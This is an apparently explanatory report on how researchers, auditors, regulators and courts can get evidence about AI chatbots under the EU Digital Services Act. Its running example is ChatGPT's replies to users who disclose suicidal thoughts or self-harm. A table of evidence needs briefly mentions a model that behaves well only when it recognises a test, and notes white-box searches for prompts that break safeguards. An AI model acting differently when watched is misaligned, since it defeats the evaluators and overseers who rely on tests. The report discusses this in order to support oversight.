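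AlgorithmWatch asked for figures on how many people still click through to websites, because it fears that newspapers and other reliable sources will lose the visitors they depend on. Google says it has assessed the risks of AI Overviews. Oliver Marsh, AlgorithmWatch's head of tech research, says that companies keep asking outsiders to trust their risk assessments, and that researchers may now get to see the data themselves.

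The figures could still be hard to interpret. Suppose people click on a website after 60% of searches without an AI Overview and 40% of searches with one. Google could reply that it shows the summaries mostly for simple questions, such as the height of a mountain, where people rarely clicked anyway. An A/B test in which Google showed summaries to a random half of users for the same kinds of searches would give a better comparison, so the request should ask for the results of any such test.

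It isn't clear what happened to the request. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch "is already using" its vetted access to investigate AI Overviews, but Weller said twelve days later that coordinators hadn't approved any applications. AlgorithmWatch itself has only described making the request, and neither an approval nor any Google data seems to be public. Vermeulen and Lemoine most likely meant the application.

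### Whether the right covers ordinary chat

Our researcher has another problem, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine and that designation may not cover ordinary chat. Only about 6% of the ChatGPT turns in the donated logs studied by Amani and colleagues involved a web search.

Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a way around this. Article 34(1) requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and they think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. They add that the designation decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. ChatGPT's ability to decide during a conversation whether to search also supports this reading. Someone who types "I can't go on" might get a reply based on a web search for a local helpline, or one without a search, and may not notice the difference.

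There are also good arguments against treating ordinary chat as related to the designated service. Vermeulen and Lemoine themselves mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, even though both are in the same app. Article 34(2) requires platforms to consider systems such as recommendation, moderation and advertising, which all help to run the designated service. Ordinary chat looks more like a second service that uses the same model. If sharing technology were enough, a company's email service might count as related to its search engine.

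The strongest position is probably in between. The model and the safety filters are related systems in a fairly ordinary sense if ChatGPT's search replies depend on them. It is harder to argue that this brings in every conversation those systems ever handle. How good the researcher's case is would then depend on the conversation:

- If ChatGPT searched the web for the reply she wants to study, the designation clearly covers it.
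- If it searched at another point in the same conversation, she can argue that the search results and the rest of the conversation affect each other.
- If it never searched, she can argue that she needs the conversation for comparison. Nobody can tell whether ChatGPT searches for a helpline when it should without looking at the times it didn't search.

The comparison argument seems good enough to justify a sample of conversations without a search, but perhaps not a study made up mostly of such conversations. No regulator or court appears to have decided the question. OpenAI can seek an amendment on only two grounds, and neither covers a claim that the data falls outside the designated service, so it would probably have to take that claim to an Irish court.

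Vermeulen and Lemoine also argue that even if ordinary chat isn't a related system, the way OpenAI designs and trains the model affects the search replies that millions of people see. A researcher could therefore request records about the model's design, though these wouldn't show what ChatGPT said to distressed people.

### How much researchers should be able to ask for

Platforms and researchers disagree about how far the right should go, including what the word "data" covers. Annabell points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines it. She examined ten responses to the Commission's 2024 consultation, covering 15 of the 25 designated services. Amazon and Booking.com argued that "data" should mean only quantitative raw datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta said that companies shouldn't have to create new data, for instance by building tools to record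 what they don't already record.

Annabell argues that the lack of a definition benefits companies, because they can adopt a narrow one that covers only fixed sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. That would exclude a researcher who wants to read moderation guidelines or a few hundred conversations. But it can also help researchers. Coimisiún na Meán says they can request any type of data if they meet the conditions, and the Commission's list of examples includes changelogs, which are hardly a dataset in Amazon's sense. Meta's objection is more reasonable. A right to obtain records doesn't obviously include a right to make a company produce new ones, although extracting or combining existing records shouldn't count as creating data.

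Another worry is that researchers will request a huge amount of data and hope to find something interesting. Platforms can object that this exposes users for no good reason, and the necessity rule is meant to prevent it. But Article 40(4) covers research that helps to detect risks, and researchers cannot detect an unknown risk if they must already know which records will reveal it.

The application procedure encourages researchers to request too much data, because anyone who forgets a field has to apply again and may wait another 80 working days. Better data catalogues would help, as would a small test sample before the main request, which a researcher could propose as the first stage of a single application.

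Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusing access. A researcher in a secure environment can measure how many suicidal messages a filter missed without publishing the filter's settings. Platforms have a better case when the findings themselves would help people get around a safeguard, and the coordinator could then require the team to leave out certain details.

Privacy is the most serious objection. The platforms told the Commission that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers might handle it negligently. Weller answers that the same platforms regularly sell such data. This is a good reply to a social network that sells access to posts, but it doesn't resolve the privacy concern for chatbots. People tell ChatGPT things they would never post, and a conversation about suicide can identify someone even without a name. Unlike data donors, these users couldn't inspect their records,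 delete parts of them or refuse to share them.

Asking everyone for consent would bring back the selection bias of data donation, so the practical compromise is to collect less, remove identifying details and keep the text in a secure environment. The European Board for Digital Services similarly calls for a balance between research, users' privacy and companies' legitimate interests. Goanta and Iamnitchi had more reason than most to complain about strict rules, but still thought they should apply to such sensitive data.

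### A model request to OpenAI

Our researcher could apply in early May 2027, when she would have three months of data from after OpenAI's duties began. A decision would be due in late August. The main parts of her application might look like this.

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Question | When adults in the EU tell ChatGPT that they have suicidal thoughts, how often does it encourage self-harm or fail to suggest help? Is this more common in long conversations? |
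| Systemic risk | Serious harm to physical and mental well-being |
| Measure to assess | OpenAI's filters for self-harm and what ChatGPT does when they flag a message |
| Period | 1 February to 30 April 2027 |
| Amount | 10,000 conversations: 2,000 that a filter flagged, 4,000 that scored just below its limit and 4,000 chosen at random from the rest. Half of each group should include a web search |
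| Why other sources won't do | Donated chats leave out people who refuse. Tests with invented messages don't show what real users see |
| Publication | A free report with totals and percentages, no quotations from users and no figure based on fewer than ten people |

Each field needs its own reason.

| Field | Why the study needs it |
|---|---|
| Random codes for the user and the conversation | To tell whether many cases come from a few people, without account names |
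| Text of messages and replies, with names and contact details removed | To judge what ChatGPT said |
| Position of each message and time since the one before | To test whether replies get worse in long conversations |
| Model version and system prompt version | To separate a change in the product from a change in its users |
| Whether ChatGPT searched the web, and for what | To compare replies with and without a search |
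| Filter category, score and any action that followed | To find out what the filters missed |
| Total number of conversations in each group, with and without a search | To turn sample figures into estimates for all conversations |
| Changelog of the filters, and results of any A/B tests on replies to suicidal users | To explain sudden changes |

She has left out country, gender and the user's other conversations, which would be interesting but aren't needed to answer her question. She has also left out minors, whose data would need stronger safeguards and probably a separate application.

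For security, she could propose that OpenAI or an independent data centre host the conversations in a secure environment. Four named researchers would each have their own login. They would label the conversations with an AI model that runs inside the environment, check a sample by hand, and export only tables that a second person had reviewed. Nobody would try to identify a user. The application would include a data protection impact assessment, an incident plan, a commitment letter from the university and an end date. She should also explain how the team will support members who spend weeks reading about suicide, though no condition requires this.

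The three groups of conversations matter because OpenAI's filters can't be used to detect their own mistakes. The researcher's results below are invented and, for simplicity, combine conversations with and without a search.

| Group | All conversations | Sample | Suicidal thoughts in the sample | Harmful replies among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 60 |
| Just below the limit | 900,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 20 |
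| All others | 99 million | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the flagged group, 60 of 1,500 replies (4%) were harmful. Scaling up the samples from the first two groups gives about 120,000 conversations with suicidal thoughts, of which about 7,500 (about 6%) had harmful replies. If OpenAI had provided only flagged conversations, she would have missed more than half of the harmful replies.

The last group is still a problem. Finding no cases in 4,000 conversations means, with 95% confidence, that the true share is below about 0.075%. But 0.075% of 99 million is about 74,000 conversations, enough to change her result considerably. She should ask to run her labelling model on a much larger random sample inside the secure environment and have people read only the conversations it flags. This is more intrusive in one sense, because a machine processes more conversations, but people read far fewer of them.

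She should also plan for OpenAI's objections. If OpenAI doesn't store filter scores, she could drop the middle group and take a larger random sample instead. If it argues that the designation doesn't cover ordinary chat, she could still run a smaller study on the conversations that include a web search. Putting both alternatives in the application would let the coordinator choose a narrower version, so she might not have to start again.

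## How these routes compare with formal audits

Formal auditors already get much deeper access to platforms' systems than vetted researchers, who are still waiting for a first approval. Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform and search engine to undergo an audit at least once a year. The auditor can read internal records, run tests and question engineers, but it works under a contract with the company it examines, which also pays for the audit.

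### How an Article 37 audit works

The company chooses its own auditor. Google, for example, appointed the accounting firm EY for a second year, according to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit*, limits this choice. The auditor can't sell the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before or after the audit. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

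The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the company to describe its internal controls and explain its algorithms before the audit starts. The company must then give the auditor access to any data the audit needs, including personal data, and to its IT systems, test environments, staff and premises. An auditor who notices something odd in the safety logs can ask an engineer about it the next day, whereas a vetted researcher has to list the records she wants before she has seen any of them.

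The audit covers the company's duties under Chapter III of the DSA, which include handling complaints, assessing systemic risks and giving researchers data. The auditor designs the tests, but it has to base its criteria on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance. Suppose a chatbot company sets itself a target of showing a helpline in 90% of conversations that mention self-harm, and the auditor measures 92%. An auditor that thinks 90% is rather low can still conclude that the company complies, and add a comment about the benchmark. It could also reach a negative conclusion, because it has to judge whether the company's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective".

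For each duty, the conclusion is positive, positive with comments or negative, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The company then has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations. It can decline to follow them if it gives reasons and describes what it has done instead.

The company must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the audit, but it can remove confidential information first. The published report on Google Play (Google, 2025) opens with management's statement on compliance, followed by the accountants' report.

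ChatGPT's first audit report is due by about the start of 2028, and the public might not see it until that spring. A newly designated service's first audit period starts four months after notification, and the auditor has up to a year from then to finish the report. Under the regulation, auditors of "chat functionalities" that use large language models should first assess the company's controls and then choose tests accordingly, with a wider mix of methods if the controls are weak.

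### What auditors have found

In the 2025 round, 19 services received negative opinions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only the adult webcam site Stripchat received a fully positive one.

Most of the conclusions on individual duties were positive. KPMG (2026), which isn't a neutral observer because it has audited TikTok, counted 79% as positive, 15% as positive with comments and 6% as negative, compared with 72%, 17% and 11% the year before. These figures are compatible with the many negative overall opinions, because failing a single duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a company had 50 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, it would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one. The overall opinion is therefore nearly useless for comparing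 companies, and the conclusion on the specific duty a reader cares about is more informative. The most common failure, found in 43% of reports, had little to do with AI. It concerned the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it.

The conclusions on systemic risk matter more for studying AI, but they may not go very deep. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the 2024 round and found that the auditors had mostly checked procedures, such as whether the company had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. A company with good paperwork could pass such a check even if its feed harms people.

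TikTok's 2024 audit was weak evidence that its recommender was safe. The auditor reached no negative conclusions on how TikTok assessed and reduced systemic risks, and X was the only provider to receive any on these duties that year. But on 6 November 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had failed in both duties over the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the feed can keep recommending similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image to someone who has watched a few. The two judgements may cover different periods, and TikTok can still contest the Commission's.

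Some duties on recommender systems are much easier to audit than others. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines first-round audit reports on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, including the duty to offer users a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. An auditor can confirm that such a feed exists by switching it on. The auditor would need experiments or long viewing histories to find out whether the ordinary feed leads a sad teenager to increasingly sad videos.

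On 1 December, when companies had published many but not all of the 2026 reports, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described their main themes. The clearest example of an auditor disagreeing with its client comes from Pornhub's audit. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, but the company did not change its position.

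Generative AI now appears throughout the companies' own risk assessments, which auditors then examine. Google added the risks that people use AI when thinking about suicide and self-harm, and that they form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but it was unclear what share of its AI-generated videos these made up. X acknowledged that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly treated this as a problem with images made elsewhere. An auditor should challenge that, given what Grok had been producing on X itself. The Commission's investigation of X over Grok also covers the company's auditing duties, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

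Auditors also have to check whether a service complies with Article 40, and they could do this far better than outsiders, who have to rely on the few cases that researchers report to the public tracker. An auditor should therefore do more than confirm that an application form exists. It can count every application a platform received, read the refusals and compare them with the legal conditions. It can also compare the data researchers get with what users saw, including posts that have since disappeared from the interface.

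### Regulators, agreements and courts

The Commission has the strongest powers to look inside a designated service. It can demand information, interview people, inspect premises and order a company to give access to and explain its databases and algorithms. Companies must also keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years and hand them over on request. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists requests for information and formal investigations among several enforcement measures. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover or accept binding commitments to change.

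Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models in some circumstances, and request access to them through an API or to their source code. This matters for models such as Claude, which the DSA mostly doesn't cover. But under both laws, the Commission chooses its own priorities and usually keeps the data it collects confidential.

The UK has a type of report that falls between an audit and an investigation. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes how a "skilled person" can examine a service to help Ofcom investigate a possible breach or understand the service's risks. The regulator's needs determine what the report examines, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of an Article 37 audit.

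Some AI developers also let outsiders, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, evaluate their models by agreement, often before release. Evaluators may get a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, or more computing power than ordinary users have. They can run thousands of controlled tests, but the developer can refuse access, limit what they publish or end the arrangement. Evaluators also rarely see users' conversations.

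Courts can order a company to disclose records relevant to a lawsuit. In a US copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million "de-identified" ChatGPT logs, according to Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court*. The figure was originally 120 million. If those logs are a random sample, a type of reply that occurs once in a million conversations should appear in them about 20 times, whereas a typical donation study would probably miss it.

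A court can also order a company to keep records it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems after 30 days, but an earlier order in a case involving the New York Times required it to keep consumer chats indefinitely. That requirement ended in September 2025. Data exports can't recover deleted chats. But disclosure in the case is meant to settle a copyright dispute, and safety researchers have no right to use the logs. The people who wrote the messages also didn't agree to have them kept or disclosed.

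### What each kind of access can prove

Someone who can only send messages to a system and read its replies has black-box access. White-box access lets an evaluator examine the model itself, including its weights. With the weights, an evaluator can measure activity inside the model while it writes a reply, retrain it slightly to see whether a hidden ability returns, or search systematically for prompts that break its safeguards. The surrounding code shows how the model works with other parts of the system, such as a filter for self-harm content. Internal documents show what the company knew and why it made its decisions.

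The right kind of access depends on the claim being checked, so access to a model's weights is not always the most useful. An evaluator with the weights but no logs couldn't say how many teenagers had told the chatbot about self-harm, or how it had replied.

| Claim | Access needed |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can give a teenager dangerous advice | Querying. One genuine reply is enough |
| It gave dangerous advice to a particular teenager | That person's records |
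| It gives dangerous advice in 2% of such conversations | A representative sample of records |
| An update made its replies worse | Both versions to query, or records from before and after with a log of other changes |
| A filter prevents most of the harmful replies | Querying with the filter off, or the filter's records |
| The model behaves well only when it recognises a test | Records of real use to compare with tests. Weights may help to explain the difference |
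| The company knew about a fault and delayed fixing it | Internal documents |
| The chatbot will never give dangerous advice | No access is enough, though weights allow a more thorough search for failures |

People often support a claim from one row of the table with evidence from another. For example, a company might respond to a log of a harmful conversation by citing its excellent test results. Both the log and the results can be accurate, because the log records what happened to a user, while the tests measure how the model did on the company's questions.

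### The routes side by side

The first table compares the evidence that each route can produce.

| Route | Who sets the question | Depth | Representativeness | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access request | The person | Stored records about one person | None beyond that person | Good, if requests are well spaced |
| Data donation | The researcher | Full conversations, few internal records | Limited by selection bias | Fair, with new donors each time |
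| Publicly accessible data | The researcher | Only what is visible | Good for public posts, if few are missing | Good while the tool or scraper works |
| Vetted researcher access | The researcher, with a coordinator's approval | The internal records in the request | Potentially excellent | Poor, since a new study needs a new application |
| Formal audit | The DSA, with the company's benchmarks | Records, systems and staff | Potentially excellent, depending on the sample | Yearly |
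| Commission investigation | The Commission | Almost anything relevant to a breach | Potentially excellent | Rare |
| Evaluation by agreement | The evaluator and the developer | The model, sometimes without safeguards | Poor for real use | Good while the developer agrees |
| Court-ordered disclosure | The parties and the judge | Records and documents relevant to the case | Depends on the sample | Very poor |

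The second table covers independence, cost and what happens if the evidence reveals a problem.

| Route | Independence from the company | Cost and time | Power to compel a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access request | High, though the company selects the records | Usually free, one to three months | The person can complain or sue |
| Data donation | High, though the company designs the export | Payments and staff, several months | None |
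| Publicly accessible data | High, though the company screens applicants | Should be free, from weeks to a court case | None |
| Vetted researcher access | High | Staff and security, at least several months | None |
| Formal audit | The company chooses and pays | The company pays, about a year | Recommendations that the company can decline |
| Commission investigation | High | Public money, often years | Fines and binding commitments |
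| Evaluation by agreement | Depends on the contract | Often weeks, with expert staff | None |
| Court-ordered disclosure | High, since the parties are opponents | Very expensive, often years | Damages and court orders |

The routes that are easiest for outsiders to start have the least power to make a company change, so no route is best on everything.

### One question through every route

One example is the question of whether ChatGPT responds safely when minors disclose self-harm. A safe reply here does not encourage self-harm or explain how to do it, takes the disclosure seriously and suggests human help.

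The easiest way to start is for a tester to pose as a 15-year-old and describe self-harm in many different ways. She could state this age in half of the chats and only hint at it in the others, perhaps by mentioning a maths teacher. This can prove that ChatGPT sometimes gives a dangerous reply, and it may show that the reply depends on how obvious the age is. Like any test from outside, it can't show how often real teenagers get such replies.

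A 16-year-old who really had such a conversation could make an access request for her messages, any safety flags and OpenAI's estimate of her age. If OpenAI had estimated that she was 24, this might explain why ChatGPT treated her as an adult. Pooled requests could show whether other volunteers had the same problem. A younger child might need a parent to make the request, and the parent would then probably see the conversation.

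The need for parental permission is a worse problem for data donation. Studies of minors normally require it, so they will lose many teenagers who told ChatGPT about self-harm precisely because they hadn't told their parents. Researchers could instead ask 18- and 19-year-olds to donate chats from when they were minors. They wouldn't need parental permission and would know each donor's real age, but the replies would come from older versions of ChatGPT.

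Public data might help a little. Reddit is now a very large platform, so from January 2027 researchers could request public posts in which young people describe what ChatGPT told them. These posts could alert researchers to types of failure they hadn't thought of. But users can fake screenshots, and they rarely post about ordinary, sensible replies.

A vetted researcher could estimate the rate across all users if the coordinator accepts strong safeguards for minors' data and agrees that the request can cover ordinary chat. She would still have to identify which users are minors. In an invented example, 1,000 minors disclose self-harm in a month. OpenAI's age estimate recognises 700 of them as minors, and 95% of those get a safe reply. ChatGPT treats the other 300 as adults, and only 70% of them get a safe reply. The true rate is 87.5%, but a researcher who selects records by estimated age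 will calculate 95%. She should also sample from accounts that OpenAI thinks belong to adults and look for signs of a younger user, such as a mention of homework.

An auditor could check the age estimates directly, test the self-harm filter and ask engineers why it misses certain phrases. Under the regulation, auditors should consider minors when they choose a sample. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) proposes designing audits around concrete risk scenarios, and the same approach would suit a chatbot. "A 14-year-old mentions cutting herself after two hours of homework help" is much easier to test than "risks to minors". But the auditor might only confirm that OpenAI has a policy on self-harm and follows it, and the published report might not include a failure rate.

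With OpenAI's agreement, outside evaluators could run thousands of such scenarios with the filter on and off, which would show how much of the protection comes from the model itself. They could also compare a new version with the old one before any teenager uses it. However, the teenagers in these tests would be invented and may write quite differently from real ones.

The Commission could demand the failure rate, the age estimates and any internal warnings, and then require OpenAI to fix the problem. But it might not choose to investigate this question, and an investigation could outlast several versions of the model. A lawsuit by one family might produce their child's whole history and the company's internal messages about similar cases. That could establish what happened to the child and what the company knew, but not how common such cases were. If the case settles, the public may see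 very little of this evidence.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to go easy on it. AlgorithmWatch (2023) calls Article 37 audits second-party audits, to distinguish them from third-party audits by independent outsiders, and points to the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. It also finds the lack of oversight of auditors stark compared with the elaborate vetting of researchers. Under the final rules, the audited company checks that its auditor is independent and competent.

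The usual reply is that auditors must follow professional standards, and that a bad audit can ruin their reputation or expose them to legal liability. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, did not survive the scandal. The results lend this reply some support, since auditors gave 19 negative opinions in 2025 and FTI Consulting has now failed Pornhub on child protection twice.

However, liability seems a weaker safeguard here than in finance. Investors who rely on false accounts can point to the money they lost. A teenager who got a dangerous reply from a chatbot has almost certainly never read its audit report, so she would struggle to hold the auditor responsible.

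The company's influence over the criteria is probably a bigger problem than dishonest auditors, because even a scrupulous auditor who applies a low benchmark may produce a reassuring report. At least some of the published reports reveal these benchmarks, so outsiders can argue that they are too low. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts the benchmarks among the reports' useful disclosures.

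AlgorithmWatch wants independent auditors, especially non-profits, to have funding that doesn't depend on demand from platforms. The Commission could provide this by appointing auditors and paying them from the yearly supervision fee it already charges very large services. This would need a change in the law, but it would remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

### Outsiders who see only part of the data

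Companies can also complain that outside researchers misread the fragments they get. Suppose a girl mentions self-harm in a donated conversation, and a researcher counts the reply as a failure because its text contains no helpline. ChatGPT may have shown the number in a separate banner that the export doesn't include. The replayed prompts from the web search study are a real example of this risk, because the logs alone would have made Claude look as if it tends not to search.

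This objection is serious for rates and explanations based on partial data, but much weaker for a claim that something happened at least once. If a genuine log shows ChatGPT giving a child instructions for self-harm, then it happened, whatever other conversations contain.

Researchers working from incomplete records can ask donors for screenshots, publish their definitions and send their findings to the company before publication. The company holds the missing records, so it can correct a mistake by showing, for example, how often a banner appeared. If it says only that the researchers lack context, readers should give the objection less weight.

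Auditors also work from partial data, and the regulation requires them to justify the size of their sample and how they chose it. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines what sampling could contribute to DSA audits. Other researchers can often check an outsider's method in detail, but they may not be able to do the same for an audit, because the company can remove confidential parts from the report it publishes. The Commission and the national coordinator receive the complete report.

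### Checking an audit against donated records

Donated records are most useful when an audit report makes a claim specific enough to test. In an invented example, an auditor reports that ChatGPT showed a helpline in 98% of conversations in which minors disclosed self-harm. A researcher then collects one such conversation from each of 60 young people and finds that nine of the conversations (15%) showed no helpline.

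If the auditor's figure applied to her donors, she would expect about one failure. The chance of nine or more would be less than one in 100,000, so bad luck isn't a plausible explanation. She should first check that she is using the auditor's definition of a disclosure, covering the same period and counting any banners.

Next, she can work out how much selection bias would explain the gap. For a true failure rate of 2% to appear as 15%, young people who didn't see a helpline would have to be almost nine times as likely to take part as those who did. That is quite possible if she recruited through a support group for people harmed by chatbots. It is much less likely if she advertised a general study of how students use ChatGPT.

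She can then look for the cause. Each of the nine donors could make an access request for the safety flags on their conversation. Suppose OpenAI's replies show it had flagged only two of the nine conversations. If the audit report says the auditor drew its sample from flagged conversations, she has a good explanation for the difference, because the auditor would not have seen most of the failures.

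She should send this to the auditor before the next audit, as well as to the Commission and the Irish coordinator. Under the regulation, an auditor must run tests where it has "reasonable doubts" about compliance with a duty, and outside evidence can give rise to such doubts. The regulation lists published research by vetted researchers among the evidence auditors may use, but the list isn't exhaustive, so a donation study could count too. AlgorithmWatch wanted the rules to cover evidence from non-vetted researchers explicitly, which would have made it harder for an auditor to ignore her.

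If she had found only one failure among the 60, her result would have been consistent with the auditor's figure, but also with a true failure rate as high as about 9%, even if her donors were a random sample.
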